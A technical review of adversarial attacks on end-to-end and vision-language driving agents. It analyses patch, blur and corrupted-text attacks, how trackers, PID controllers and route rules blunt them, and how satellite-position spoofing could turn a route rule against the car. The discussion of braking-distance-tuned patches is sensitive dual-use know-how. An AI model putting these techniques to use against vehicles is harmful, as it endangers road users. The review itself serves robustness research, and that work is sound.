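Two attacks took Transfuser's score from 100 to almost zero. Under the blur, the car collided 11 times and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Under the strongest strips, it committed no infractions but moved only about three metres, then stood still until CARLA ended the run. The two attacks look equally harmful from the scores alone, and the abstract's headline figure, a fall of "up to 99%", could describe either one.

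Interfuser's results are misleading in another way. It has a safety controller that limits its commands, and even without an attack it drove so slowly and made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time at 74% of the route, for a score of 74. With the fainter ghost objects, it finished the route but ran a red light, for a score of 70. The attack lowered its score by four points, although the benign run had no traffic violation and the attacked run had one. In three attacked runs, Interfuser scored 100, which is higher than its score without an attack.

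The researchers also altered only every fourth or every eleventh image. Transfuser collided twice when one image in eleven, or about two a second, was blurred. Some of the other results don't rise or fall steadily with how often images were altered. With the fainter ghost objects, Transfuser scored 23.4 when every image was altered, 1.1 when every fourth was, and 60 when every eleventh was. Sahu and colleagues suggest that this depends on when the altered images appear relative to events on the road. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since each setting appears to have had only one run and CARLA results vary from run to run. The paper's statement that ghost objects do more damage at the higher limit holds in three of its six comparisons. Two show no difference, and one shows the opposite.

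Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses. The infraction counts, summed over each agent's 18 attacked runs, are more mixed. Transfuser had 51 collisions and ran 4 red lights, while Interfuser had 13 collisions and ran 12 red lights. A run with one collision, no other infraction and a penalty of 0.5 must have involved a pedestrian. By this reasoning, Interfuser hit a pedestrian in four attacked runs and Transfuser in one. These counts are small and come from one route, and the two agents differ in much more than the safety controller. Measuring how many collisions the controller prevented would require running Interfuser with it switched off.

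The paper also presents a detector that correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as attacked or normal. The attacks in those samples were the same three it was trained on. The researchers did not connect the detector to either agent, so its effect on collisions is unknown. They leave for future work a backup controller that would respond to its warnings, for instance by parking the car.

### Why standing still counts as comfortable

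Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly reflects how much of the time the car is stationary. Across eight models, the correlation between the two was r = 0.97. The score is therefore a poor measure of the discomfort caused by a safety layer that brakes too often.

Bench2Drive divides each run into one-second segments. Its comfort score is the share of segments in which the car's acceleration, its turning rate and the changes in both stay within nuPlan's limits, which describe human driving. The software that computes the score has several errors. It assumes 10 measurements a second when CARLA supplies 20, which doubles the measured jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the turning rates about 57-fold. As a result, the car fails almost every segment in which it moves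 and passes every segment in which it stands still.

UniAD and VAD stood still 46% and 48% of the time. They had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores of the eight models. SparseDriveV2 stood still only 7% of the time and had the lowest comfort score.

Suppose a car moves throughout a 30-second benign run and fails every segment, so its comfort score is 0. In a second run, a safety layer brakes hard after ten seconds and then holds the car in place for 60 seconds until the run ends. The segments where the car is stationary all pass, so the score rises to 60/70, or 86%, even though the car made an emergency stop and then blocked the road. The study compared driving models, not safety layers, but the score is calculated the same way for both.

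Correcting the software errors reduced the correlation with stationary time only to 0.66, because each second a car spent parked still counted as a comfortable segment. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore divided each route into 100 sections of equal length instead of one-second segments. Stationary time then added nothing to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Testers can compute the corrected score from logged movements without repeating the simulation. They need to report route completion alongside it, because the score doesn't account for distance the car never covered, and a run that ends after three smooth metres can look comfortable.

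### What the simulated images leave out

A patch or a sensor attack reaches the agent only through rendered images, and CARLA's images differ from photographs. Koran and colleagues point to their simplified textures and uniform lighting. They took a video model trained on real footage, left its main part unchanged and trained small added parts to recognise collisions in CARLA clips. The model scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Retraining the main part as well raised the score only to 0.67. The experiment did not involve attacks, but it suggests that a network may not respond to CARLA's images as it does to real ones.

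Simulation could overstate or understate the effect of a printed patch. A simulated patch keeps its exact colours, whereas printing, sunlight, dirt and the camera's automatic exposure may all weaken a real one. But an agent trained on real images may do worse in CARLA even without an attack, and so be easier to mislead there. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, the bus-shelter patch that Fernandez and colleagues simulated would be only 50 to 70 pixels across, even near the crossing, and the way the renderer shrinks the pattern to that size can determine whether any of it remains visible. Simulators that reconstruct real drives have more realistic lighting and textures, but their images tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, which is where a successful attack would send it.

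Sensor attacks are even harder to imitate. Sahu and colleagues used software to add blur and strips to finished images, with perfect control over which images they altered. They did not simulate the loudspeaker or transmitter needed to produce these effects in a moving car, at a distance and through background noise. Their collision counts are therefore evidence of how the agents drive with damaged images, but not of how often a real attacker could cause such damage.

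## Attacks measured both on the model and in closed loop

A few studies have measured the same attack both on a model's output and in closed-loop driving. In some, most of the effect disappears once the car drives itself, while in others the closed-loop figure is more than twice the open-loop one. Part of the difference comes from how cars brake and how driving software retains past detections. The rest comes from researchers using "attack success" for quite different events.

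### Stop signs and braking distance

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested a traditional modular system, not an end-to-end agent. The researchers printed stop signs with patches from three published attacks and filmed them from a driver's angle at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They ran four object detectors on the footage and recorded how often each missed the sign in each distance band (most bands were 5 metres wide). They then had a complete driving system approach a stop sign in the SVL simulator and randomly deleted its detections at the measured rates.

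The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5.2 to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distance bands. In closed loop, at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), no attack made the car cross the stop line in any of the ten runs per setting. With only ten runs per setting, though, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

The 71.2% is for YOLO v2, an old detector that can't detect even a normal stop sign beyond 20 metres. If we average the paper's benign detection rates in the same way, YOLO v2 misses an unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the patch added only about five percentage points. By the same calculation, the newer YOLO v5 misses the sign in 26% of frames without the patch and 41% with it.

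A detector with such a short range also fails without an attack if the car is going fast enough. In a later table, the researchers leave out three of the nine detector-speed combinations because the car crossed the line in benign runs, although their first table lists no benign violations. The result of zero violations is best read as applying to the other six combinations.

As with attack A in the hypothetical stop-sign example, misses at long range did little because the car still detected the sign before it had to brake. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

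d = v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLO v3 hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from more than 25 metres away. But between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames.

### How tracking changes the arithmetic

Most modular driving systems don't react to single detections. An object tracker links detections across frames, so that an object doesn't vanish when the detector misses it once. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. The researchers took their settings from Autoware, an open-source driving system that uses H = 3 and R = 5, and from a tracker in a research paper that uses H = 4 and R = 40.

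Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, and the tracker already has a track for the sign. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all of the next five frames is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that it does so in all of the next forty is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The attack is therefore much more effective against a car whose tracker drops a track after a few missed frames than against one whose tracker keeps it for many.

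The requirement for H detections in a row helps the attacker. If the attack is effective from the moment the sign comes into view, the probability of four consecutive detections is only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the tracker may never create a track. Tracking defeats an attack only if the detector recognises the sign in enough consecutive frames before the braking point. This was possible with the stop-sign attacks because they were weakest at short range.

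Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The simulation deleted detections independently at random, which makes long runs of misses rarer than they would be on a road. The closed-loop test may therefore have understated the effect of the printed signs.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considered a tracker with a memory of R = 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. It reported that an attack would have to succeed on over 98.3% of frames to hide an object, far above what any attack had achieved. Even at that rate, if misses were independent, the chance of 60 in a row would be only about 36% (0.983⁶⁰). The paper's own attack instead misled the tracker about how an object was moving, and needed only two or three consecutive frames on average. The tracker then carried the error forward, so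 a long memory protects against missed detections but also preserves false information about an object.

### Attacks designed around the braking point

The stop-sign researchers redesigned two of the attacks to work at distances between the point where the detector first picks up the sign and the point where the car must brake. The table compares the original and redesigned versions in the six settings where the car always stopped when not under attack.

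| Detector | Speed | Frames missed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The 10% result required an extra adjustment to the patch. Without it, the car stopped every time. For YOLO v3 and YOLO v5, violations rose with speed because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the patches are more effective.

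A partial redesign for YOLO v2 raised the share of missed frames over all distances only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but it raised the share of runs with violations from 0% to 90%. At the critical distances, the share of missed frames rose from 33% to 55%. The overall average barely reflected this increase because YOLO v2 misses distant signs anyway.

The violation rate also depends on how hard the car can brake. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², which stops it in 20 metres. When braking was limited to 3.4 m/s², which stops it in 36 metres, the attack caused violations in 20 to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker settings. But the study gives no results for the weaker braking without an attack. YOLO v5 detects an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so some of these cars might have crossed the line anyway.

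The original attacks did not always fail in closed loop. The researchers also tested a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. The original version, designed without considering braking distance, led to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. Averaged over distance, the original shirt hid its wearer in roughly 53 to 67% of frames, similar to the better stop-sign attacks, but it worked far better than they did at the distances that matter for braking. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v5 missed the pedestrian in 37% of frames but the stop sign in only 0.3%. The study reports no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions were due to the shirt. This matters most for YOLO v2, where the original shirt led to a collision in every run at 30 and 35 mph.

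### Hiding a sign and faking one

Some production cars keep signs in memory for much longer than a tracker would. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory. These models seem to store the sign's location and discard the sign only once the car has passed that location.

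With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work all the way along the approach, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the car misses a real sign 3% of the time and accepts a fake one 97% of the time. In a single-frame test, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time. A frame-level score can therefore overstate the success of hiding a real sign and understate the success of showing a fake one, each by about 47 points.

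Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more general version of this formula to three published hiding attacks. The attacks' average success per frame was 47.5 to 87.1%, but their estimated success against a car with memory was 5.2 to 45.1%. The researchers calculated these estimates from frame-level results and did not measure them in a moving car.

The researchers also tested printed hiding attacks on the cars themselves, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. They had prepared the attacks on other models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked in all three attempts. The researchers suspect that memory is a major reason for the failures. Their results cast doubt on this, because the one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car that had one. Many of the attacks may simply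 have failed to carry over to an unfamiliar detector. The researchers measured only whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not how it drove.

### Small errors that add up

Stopping at a sign depends on one decision, but small steering errors can snowball, as described earlier. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) calls this compounding error and explains how it arises in models trained on an expert's driving. A small mistake moves the car slightly off the expert's path, into situations that are rarer in the training data, where the model is likely to make further mistakes. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar pattern under attack, where shifts in single actions may have no effect at first but accumulate.

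A simple model shows how the same attack can grow or fade in closed loop. Let e be the car's distance from its intended path, and suppose the attack adds δ at every step:

e(next) = k · e + δ

k describes how the agent responds to being off its path. If k is below 1, the agent steers back. If k is 1, it keeps its existing error, and if k is above 1, being off the path makes its driving worse. If δ is 2 centimetres and there are ten steps a second, an agent with k = 0.9 is 20 centimetres off its path after ten seconds and will drift no further. An agent with k = 1 is 2 metres off, and one with k = 1.02 is more than 6 metres off. In an open-loop test of a single step, all three would show the same 2-centimetre error.

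An agent that keeps planning can also avoid a predicted crash, as in the earlier example of the stationary lorry. *KG-ASG* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, in which the tester changes the movements of other vehicles to provoke a collision. It finds that success rates are usually lower in closed loop because the agent keeps planning, and warns against comparing them directly with open-loop rates. These attacks last for one encounter, whereas a disturbance that acts at every step gives errors more time to build up.

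### *ReasonBreak*: more success in closed loop, but few extra collisions

In their study of corrupted text, Teymoorianfard and colleagues report higher attack success rates in closed loop than on the model alone. For attacks on the planned path, the rate rose from 33.6% to 72% on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and from 11.5% to 48% on Alpamayo 1.5. However, the two tests differed in almost everything except the model.

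| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 195 recorded samples | 50 clips in AlpaSim |
| Attacker's tries | Up to 100 corrupted texts per sample, and one success is enough | One random corrupted text at each step |
| Error | Average displacement error of the planned path | Distance between the car and its recorded position |
| Success | Error more than 1 metre above the benign error | Error more than 0.5 metres above the benign error for at least four steps in a row |
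| Alpamayo 1 | 33.6% | 72% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.5% | 48% |

The open-loop attacker can search through 100 texts for one that works, while the closed-loop attacker cannot choose its text. This alone should make the open-loop rate higher. But the closed-loop condition is easier to meet, because it requires half the deviation, at any point in the clip, and errors from earlier steps count towards it. When the researchers tried stricter limits, the closed-loop rates fell to 58 and 34% at 1 metre, and to 32 and 20% at 3 metres. The limit therefore accounts for part of the gap, though even at 1 metre the closed-loop rates remain well above the open-loop ones.

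Both tests subtract the benign error. If the car ends up 1.2 metres from the recorded position without an attack and 1.9 metres away with one, the excess is 0.7 metres and the attack counts as a success in closed loop. But subtracting one benign run does not remove random variation between runs. If two benign runs of the same clip often end up more than half a metre apart, some attacked runs will count as successes by chance. Scoring a second benign run as if it were an attack would show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such check.

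The error also includes timing. A car at 10 m/s covers half a metre in 0.05 seconds, so a car that pulls away slightly late and stays behind schedule can meet the success condition without leaving its lane. An attack success rate of 72% could therefore include a lot of harmless driving.

The collision counts suggest that many of the successful attacks were harmless. Attacks on Alpamayo 1 succeeded in 36 of 50 clips (72%), but those successes added only about three or four collisions. The open-loop test predicted that collisions would rise by 5.8 percentage points among successful path attacks. Three or four collisions in 36 clips would be a rise of 8 to 11 points, so the two tests are much closer on collisions than on success rates. But with so few clips, a single crash changes the closed-loop figure by nearly three points.

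For Alpamayo 1.5, the open-loop test predicted a larger increase, of 10.7 points, but the paper's breakdown of closed-loop incidents lists no collisions for this model. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and some attacks made it do so less often. The researchers rightly don't count this as an improvement, since an attack that changes an unstable car's path may replace one failure with another.

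The attacks on Alpamayo's written reasoning are harder to compare between open and closed loop. In open loop, they changed the meaning of the reasoning in 77 to 89% of samples on Alpamayo 1, depending on which part of the text the researchers scored. In closed loop, the main results give 48 to 62%, but a later analysis gives 78 to 90% with what appears to be the same default setting, so it is unclear whether closed loop reduced the effect. Changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so the model may describe the scene wrongly and still drive correctly, or the reverse.

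### From wrong answers to worse driving

That weak relationship matters for studies that measure an attack by a model's answers. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ADvLM, and *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAD. Both attacks perturb images. The researchers tested them on DriveLM and Dolphins, which answer questions about traffic scenes, and on LMDrive, a language-model agent that drives in CARLA. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, about three times the limit in *Off the Rails*. In these tests, ADvLM had full access to the target model and CAD had none.

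| Attack | DriveLM answers | Dolphins answers | LMDrive in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADvLM | 56.6 → 39.6 (−30%) | 42.6 → 33.0 (−23%) | Infraction score 0.787 → 0.599 (−24%) |
| CAD | 53.6 → 46.3 (−14%) | 44.9 → 34.7 (−23%) | Driving score 49.3 → 40.0 (−19%) |

The percentage losses in answers and in driving aren't comparable, though they look similar. The Dolphins score averages six kinds of task, including questions about the weather and the time of day. Under CAD, the weather score fell by 14 points and the score for traffic questions by 8. On DriveLM, the accuracy score stayed at 70% under CAD, and the loss came from the other measures.

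The driving results are hard to compare even with each other. For ADvLM, Zhang and colleagues report no driving score, only counts of individual infractions and the infraction score, which is the average of CARLA's penalty P. Over five runs, the figures for collisions with vehicles and with static objects both rose about three and a half times. The driving score reported for CAD, averaged over three runs, also depends on how much of the route the car completed. LMDrive completed 59% of the route distance without the attack and 55% with it, while its infraction score fell from 0.86 to 0.77, so some of the 18.87% loss in driving score came from distance the car did not cover. CAD also altered the camera images only every 50 frames in closed loop, but altered them for every question in open loop.

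An attack that looks harmless in open-loop question answering can still disrupt driving. The ADvLM study tested FGSM, an older and simpler attack, on two question-answering models. It lowered DriveLM's score by only half a point and slightly raised Dolphins' score. On LMDrive, however, it tripled the off-road figure and more than doubled the figure for collisions with static objects.

The CAD study ran eleven attacks on Dolphins, DriveLM and LMDrive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that the attacks compare differently in closed loop. The Spearman correlation between how far each attack lowered Dolphins' score and how far it lowered LMDrive's driving score is −0.01. With DriveLM in place of Dolphins, it is 0.14. CAD was the strongest attack on all three models, but the order of the others on Dolphins and DriveLM bore little relation to their effect on LMDrive's driving. SGA, an attack designed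 for general vision-language models, ranked ninth of eleven on Dolphins and second on LMDrive.

Some of this disagreement is noise. Many attacks differ by only one or two points of driving score, while results for a single attack varied by as much as 4.8 points either way. Random variation of this size pulls a correlation towards zero even if the true rankings agree. Differences between the models could also weaken the correlation, since an attack may suit Dolphins better than LMDrive for reasons unrelated to whether the test is open or closed loop.

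One closed-loop experiment in the ADvLM study used Dolphins, the same model that the study had attacked in its question-answering test. Dolphins issued commands to a real test vehicle while the researchers added the perturbation to the vehicle's camera images. The vehicle left its intended route in seven of ten attacked runs and in none of ten benign ones. In two of those seven runs, the vehicle gave a warning and braked within half a second. The same attack had lowered Dolphins' score on the question-answering test by 23%. The experiment covers a very narrow part of driving because the vehicle's only instruction was to go straight.

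### Which comparisons are like for like

*SoK* argues that system-level results are comparable only if they use the same scenario and metric, since braking distances alone differ greatly between motorways and local roads. *KG-ASG* compares each planner only with its own closed-loop baseline on the same scenes. The same standard can be applied to the studies above by counting how many things changed between the two figures.

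| Comparison | Model | Attack | Scenes | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs: frames missed and line crossed | Same | Same | Same distances | Different |
| Stop signs: original and redesigned attack, both in closed loop | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| *ReasonBreak*: open and closed loop | Same | Different number of tries | Different | Different |
| *ReasonBreak*: Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, both in closed loop | Different | Same | Same | Same |
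| ADvLM and CAD: answers and LMDrive's driving | Different | Same method | Different | Different |
| CAD and ten other attacks, all on LMDrive | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| ADvLM on Dolphins: answers and test vehicle | Same | Same | Different | Different |

If two results differ in only one column, the difference between them can be attributed to that column. In the first row, it measures how tracking and braking change the effect of an attack on the detector. The open-loop and closed-loop figures for *ReasonBreak* differ in three columns, so the rise from 33.6% to 72% does not show that closed-loop driving doubled the attack's effect. The lower closed-loop rate for Alpamayo 1.5 is better evidence that the newer model resists corrupted text more than the older one.

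The only open-loop and closed-loop pair in the table that differs in a single column comes from a modular system with a separate detector. *ReasonBreak* could provide such a pair for an end-to-end model with fairly little extra work. The researchers would need to run the open-loop test on the 50 closed-loop clips too, with one random corruption per step, and count predicted and actual collisions in both tests.

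## How controllers and route-following rules change an attacked command

Open-loop and closed-loop tests are hard to compare because so much differs between them. A tester can avoid this problem by recording both the model's output and the command sent to the car in the same closed-loop run. The scene and the attack are then identical, so any difference comes from the software in between, which in TCP and NEAT is a controller and a short rule that steers by the route.

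### From waypoints to steering and throttle

Chitta, Prakash and Geiger (2021), in *Supplementary Material for NEAT*, give NEAT's full procedure. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It averages the distances between consecutive waypoints to get the planned speed.
2. It picks the waypoint closest to 4 metres away and computes the angle to it, called the aim angle.
3. It computes the angle to the next point on the route and chooses between the two angles.
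4. It passes the chosen angle to a PID controller for steering.
5. It brakes fully if the model detects a red light, if the planned speed is below 0.4 m/s, or if the car is going more than 1.1 times the planned speed. Otherwise a second PID controller sets the throttle from the difference between planned and actual speed.

(Read literally, the published pseudo-code would brake a car that is already at its planned speed, so the 1.1 is presumably meant as above.)

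With NEAT's settings, the steering controller computes roughly

steering = 0.75·e + 0.75·ē + 0.3·Δe

where e is the chosen angle, ē is its average over the last 40 steps (two seconds at CARLA's usual rate) and Δe is its change since the previous step. Suppose an attack shifts e by 0.2 for a single step. Steering jumps by 0.21 and then swings to −0.06, which is too brief to move the car much. If the attack holds the shift for two seconds, steering settles at 0.30, twice what the first term alone would give. The controller therefore softens a flicker but strengthens a lasting error, and nothing in the formula rejects a wrong angle.

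The procedure also uses only part of the planned path. Suppose a car is going straight at 8 m/s, and its plan has waypoints 4, 8, 12 and 16 metres ahead at half-second intervals. The table shows two hypothetical attacks on this plan.

| Change to the plan | Average displacement | Final displacement | Effect on steering | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last waypoint moves 3 metres left | 0.75 m | 3 m | None | Planned speed rises to 8.7 m/s |
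| All waypoints move 10% closer | 1 m | 1.6 m | None | Full braking |

The sideways attack has almost twice the final displacement of the other attack, but the car doesn't turn because the waypoint at 4 metres hasn't moved. The other attack lowers the planned speed to 7.2 m/s, just enough to trigger the brake. If this attack keeps the planned speed a tenth below the actual speed, the car brakes until it stops.

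Another controller would turn the same waypoints into different commands. The agent in *Learning by Cheating* (2019) fits an arc through all its waypoints, which averages out errors in single waypoints, and steers towards a point on the arc. With that controller, the sideways attack would turn the wheel a little.

TCP uses NEAT's PID settings but adds a second source of commands. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes one branch that predicts waypoints and another that predicts steering, throttle and brake directly. The version entered in the CARLA competition averages the two steering values on straight roads, uses only the direct steering prediction in turns, and always applies the larger of the two brake values. A stopping attack therefore needs to mislead only one branch, while a steering attack on the waypoints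 loses half its effect on a straight road and all of it in a turn.

### The route rule

The route points come from a map. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports that they lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. NEAT replaces the aim angle with the angle to the next route point if either the two angles differ by more than a threshold or the route angle is smaller.

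Because of the smaller-angle condition, an attacker who can only change the camera image has some room to make the car turn too little, but almost none to make it turn too much. On a straight road with the next route point directly ahead, the route angle is close to zero, so any turn the model commands, however slight, has a larger angle and the rule replaces it. In a bend, the model can still steer less than the route requires, as long as the difference stays below the threshold.

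The rule works against patches because changing the camera image doesn't affect the route angle, but it checks only steering. Route points don't show whether the road ahead is clear, so the agent can't use them to recognise a false reason to stop.

### Patches against TCP, NEAT and Rails

Wong and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in Town 2, a small urban map in CARLA. They attacked three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, on one straight road and at one right turn. Rails predicts controls directly and receives no route points. When no patches were present, all three drove through both places without an infraction.

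The stopping attack used one patch of 4 square metres on the straight road. It stopped all three agents, and none completed the route. For TCP, the researchers also ran the route with no patch, with a patch of random noise and with a patch not adjusted for the simulator's colours and lighting. The car drove past in each case. All three repetitions gave the same result.

These control runs matter because TCP sometimes stops unnecessarily. In *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024), Liang, Baldivieso and colleagues report that unattacked TCP stopped at an ordinary advertising board in all three repeats of one route on a rainy night. Retuning only the speed controller got the car past that point, so a stop can depend on controller settings as well as on the image. They also report that the average driving score rose from 73.21 to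 77.38, but CARLA scores vary enough between runs that a gain of this size could be chance.

Wong and colleagues tried to steer the car with two patches, either pushing it left into the oncoming lane on the straight road or making it miss the right turn. At first, every attack failed. The researchers then compared the aim angle with the steering command in each run.

| Agent and place | Aim angle under attack | Steering command | Result with the agent's rules off |
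|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, straight road | Left | No left turn | Attack succeeded |
| TCP, right turn | Weaker right turn | Corrected by the route rule | Attack succeeded |
| NEAT, right turn | Weaker right turn | Same as without the patch | Attack still failed |

To test the rules separately from the patches, the researchers also replaced the aim angle with a constant left turn. The car stayed in its lane while the rules were on, but a constant angle caused a lane infraction when they were off.

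Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT's PID controller is the likely reason the patch failed even without the rules. But TCP has the same PID settings, and the attack on TCP succeeded. NEAT's controller also let the constant angle through. A likelier explanation is that the patch only weakened the right turn, and the controller's two-second average kept the earlier turn going. If the angle has been 0.3 for two seconds and drops to 0.1, the formula above gives a steering value of 0.45 before the drop, 0.23 one second after it and 0.15 after two seconds, so the car would turn right throughout.

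NEAT's model also receives the next route point as an input, even when the rule is switched off. Jaeger and colleagues forced two similar agents, TransFuser and LAV, out of their lanes and found that the models' waypoints pointed towards the nearest route point. The same tendency could have limited the patch's effect on NEAT, but no one has tested this.

Wong and colleagues also analysed the routes used in the CARLA competition and concluded that the route rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. They based this figure on the routes, not on driving tests, and it applies to an attacker who can't alter the car's position data. It doesn't show how many of the remaining locations are vulnerable.

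The driving tests cover only two places in one town. Simulated daylight bleached the patches' colours, so the researchers made the patches unlit, and CARLA displayed them in their own colours in sun or shade. Real light would change how a printed patch looks, so the stopping results may overstate what an attacker could do on a real road. The study reports no steering attack on Rails, which would have been the most useful comparison because Rails has neither a route rule nor a waypoint controller to correct its steering.

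### When the benchmark does the steering

The route rule in Wong and colleagues' study was part of the agent, whereas Bench2Drive has a similar rule in its default controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues audited Bench2Drive and found that this controller replaces the model's aim angle with the route angle when the route angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of all frames.

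The researchers switched off the replacement and ran UniAD and VAD again on ten routes.

| Model | Driving score, default controller | Driving score, replacement off | Routes succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 3 → 0 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 3 → 3 |

UniAD and VAD look equally good with the default controller. Without the replacement, UniAD's score falls by almost two thirds, while VAD's does not fall. The size of UniAD's drop is uncertain because there are only ten routes, but it is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

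The distance to the route point also differed between training and testing. For UniAD, the median was 4.9 metres in the training data and 64.6 metres in the benchmark. If the car is 1 metre to the side of its route on a straight road, a point 4.9 metres ahead is at an angle of about 11 degrees, and one 64.6 metres ahead is at less than 1 degree. The smaller angle probably makes the controller replace the model's steering more often. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also brought the distances closer to those in training, UniAD's score rose to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32.

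The audit included no attacks, so its relevance to attack research is an inference. An attack on UniAD's steering could look harmless under the default controller because, in many frames, the car wasn't using UniAD's steering. The same problem could also affect VAD. Replacing VAD's steering makes little difference to its score in benign runs, but a steering attack produces the large angles that trigger the replacement. Attack results under this controller may therefore reflect both the model's robustness and the behaviour of the test software. Of the eight models in the audit, only UniAD and VAD pass their waypoints to the default controller, so comparing either with any of the other six could also reflect the difference in controllers.

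### Why the protection is accidental

According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, the replacement in Bench2Drive is meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands. It was not designed to stop attackers, and it blocks camera attacks only while the route and the car's estimated position are correct.

An attacker could falsify the satellite-positioning signal so that the agent places the car 2 metres to the right of its true position. A route point 5 metres straight ahead would then appear about 22 degrees to the left. The model's camera-based aim may still be correct, but if it differs from the apparent direction of the route point by more than the threshold, the same rule that blocks the patch would discard it and steer towards the false point. None of these studies tested falsified positions.

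Steering by route points can also cause errors without an attack. Jaeger and colleagues show TCP and TransFuser cutting a turn at night and entering the opposing lane because the next route point was far away and the models steered straight toward it. They attribute this to behavior learned in training, not to an explicit rule, but a rule that steered toward the same distant point would also cut the turn.

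The rule can also suppress a swerve that the car needs. Suppose a van is standing 12 metres ahead, and the model plans to pass it at 8 m/s by steering 15 degrees to the left. The route point is straight ahead, so the rule changes the angle to zero but keeps the planned speed, which still comes from the waypoints around the van. The car would hit the van after 1.5 seconds unless a later plan made it brake. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues warn of such suppressed manoeuvres in Bench2Drive. A purpose-built shield would check whether the new path is clear before using it.

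### Logging the command before and after each part

For an agent with waypoints and a route rule, at least four values are worth recording at every step: the model's aim angle, the angle after the rule, the steering command sent to the car, and the car's position. Comparing them with the values from the benign run shows which of them the attack changed.

| Model's aim | Angle after the rule | Steering command | Car's path | Likely explanation |
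|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Same | The attack did not affect the model's steering |
| Changed | Same | Same | Same | The route rule blocked the change |
| Changed | Changed | Nearly the same | Same | The controller smoothed the change, or another branch diluted it |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Nearly the same | The change was too brief to move the car |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Changed | The rule caused the deviation, for example because of a false position |

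Wong and colleagues' plots show the aim angle and the final steering command, but not the angle in between, so they had to switch off the rules to find out whether the rules or the controller had blocked the patch. For NEAT, the intermediate angle would have helped explain why the attack still failed. For TCP, the log should also include the steering predicted by the direct branch, because a patch may mislead one branch and not the other.

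Running the simulation with a part switched off shows whether the car would have left its lane without that part. A log only shows where the change to the command stopped in one run.

The log should also record each time the rule replaces the model's angle, and by how much, in both benign and attacked runs. Suppose the rule acts in 55% of benign steps and 60% of attacked steps, but typically changes the angle by 1 degree in the benign run and 15 degrees under attack. The rule is then doing far more of the steering under attack, even though it acts only slightly more often.

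## How rule-based shields work and what information they use

A purpose-built shield, unlike the route rule in TCP and NEAT, compares the car's position and speed with those of the vehicles and people around it, and changes the command when a safety rule requires it. How well this works under attack depends on where the shield gets those positions and speeds, and on whether its command is final.

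### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

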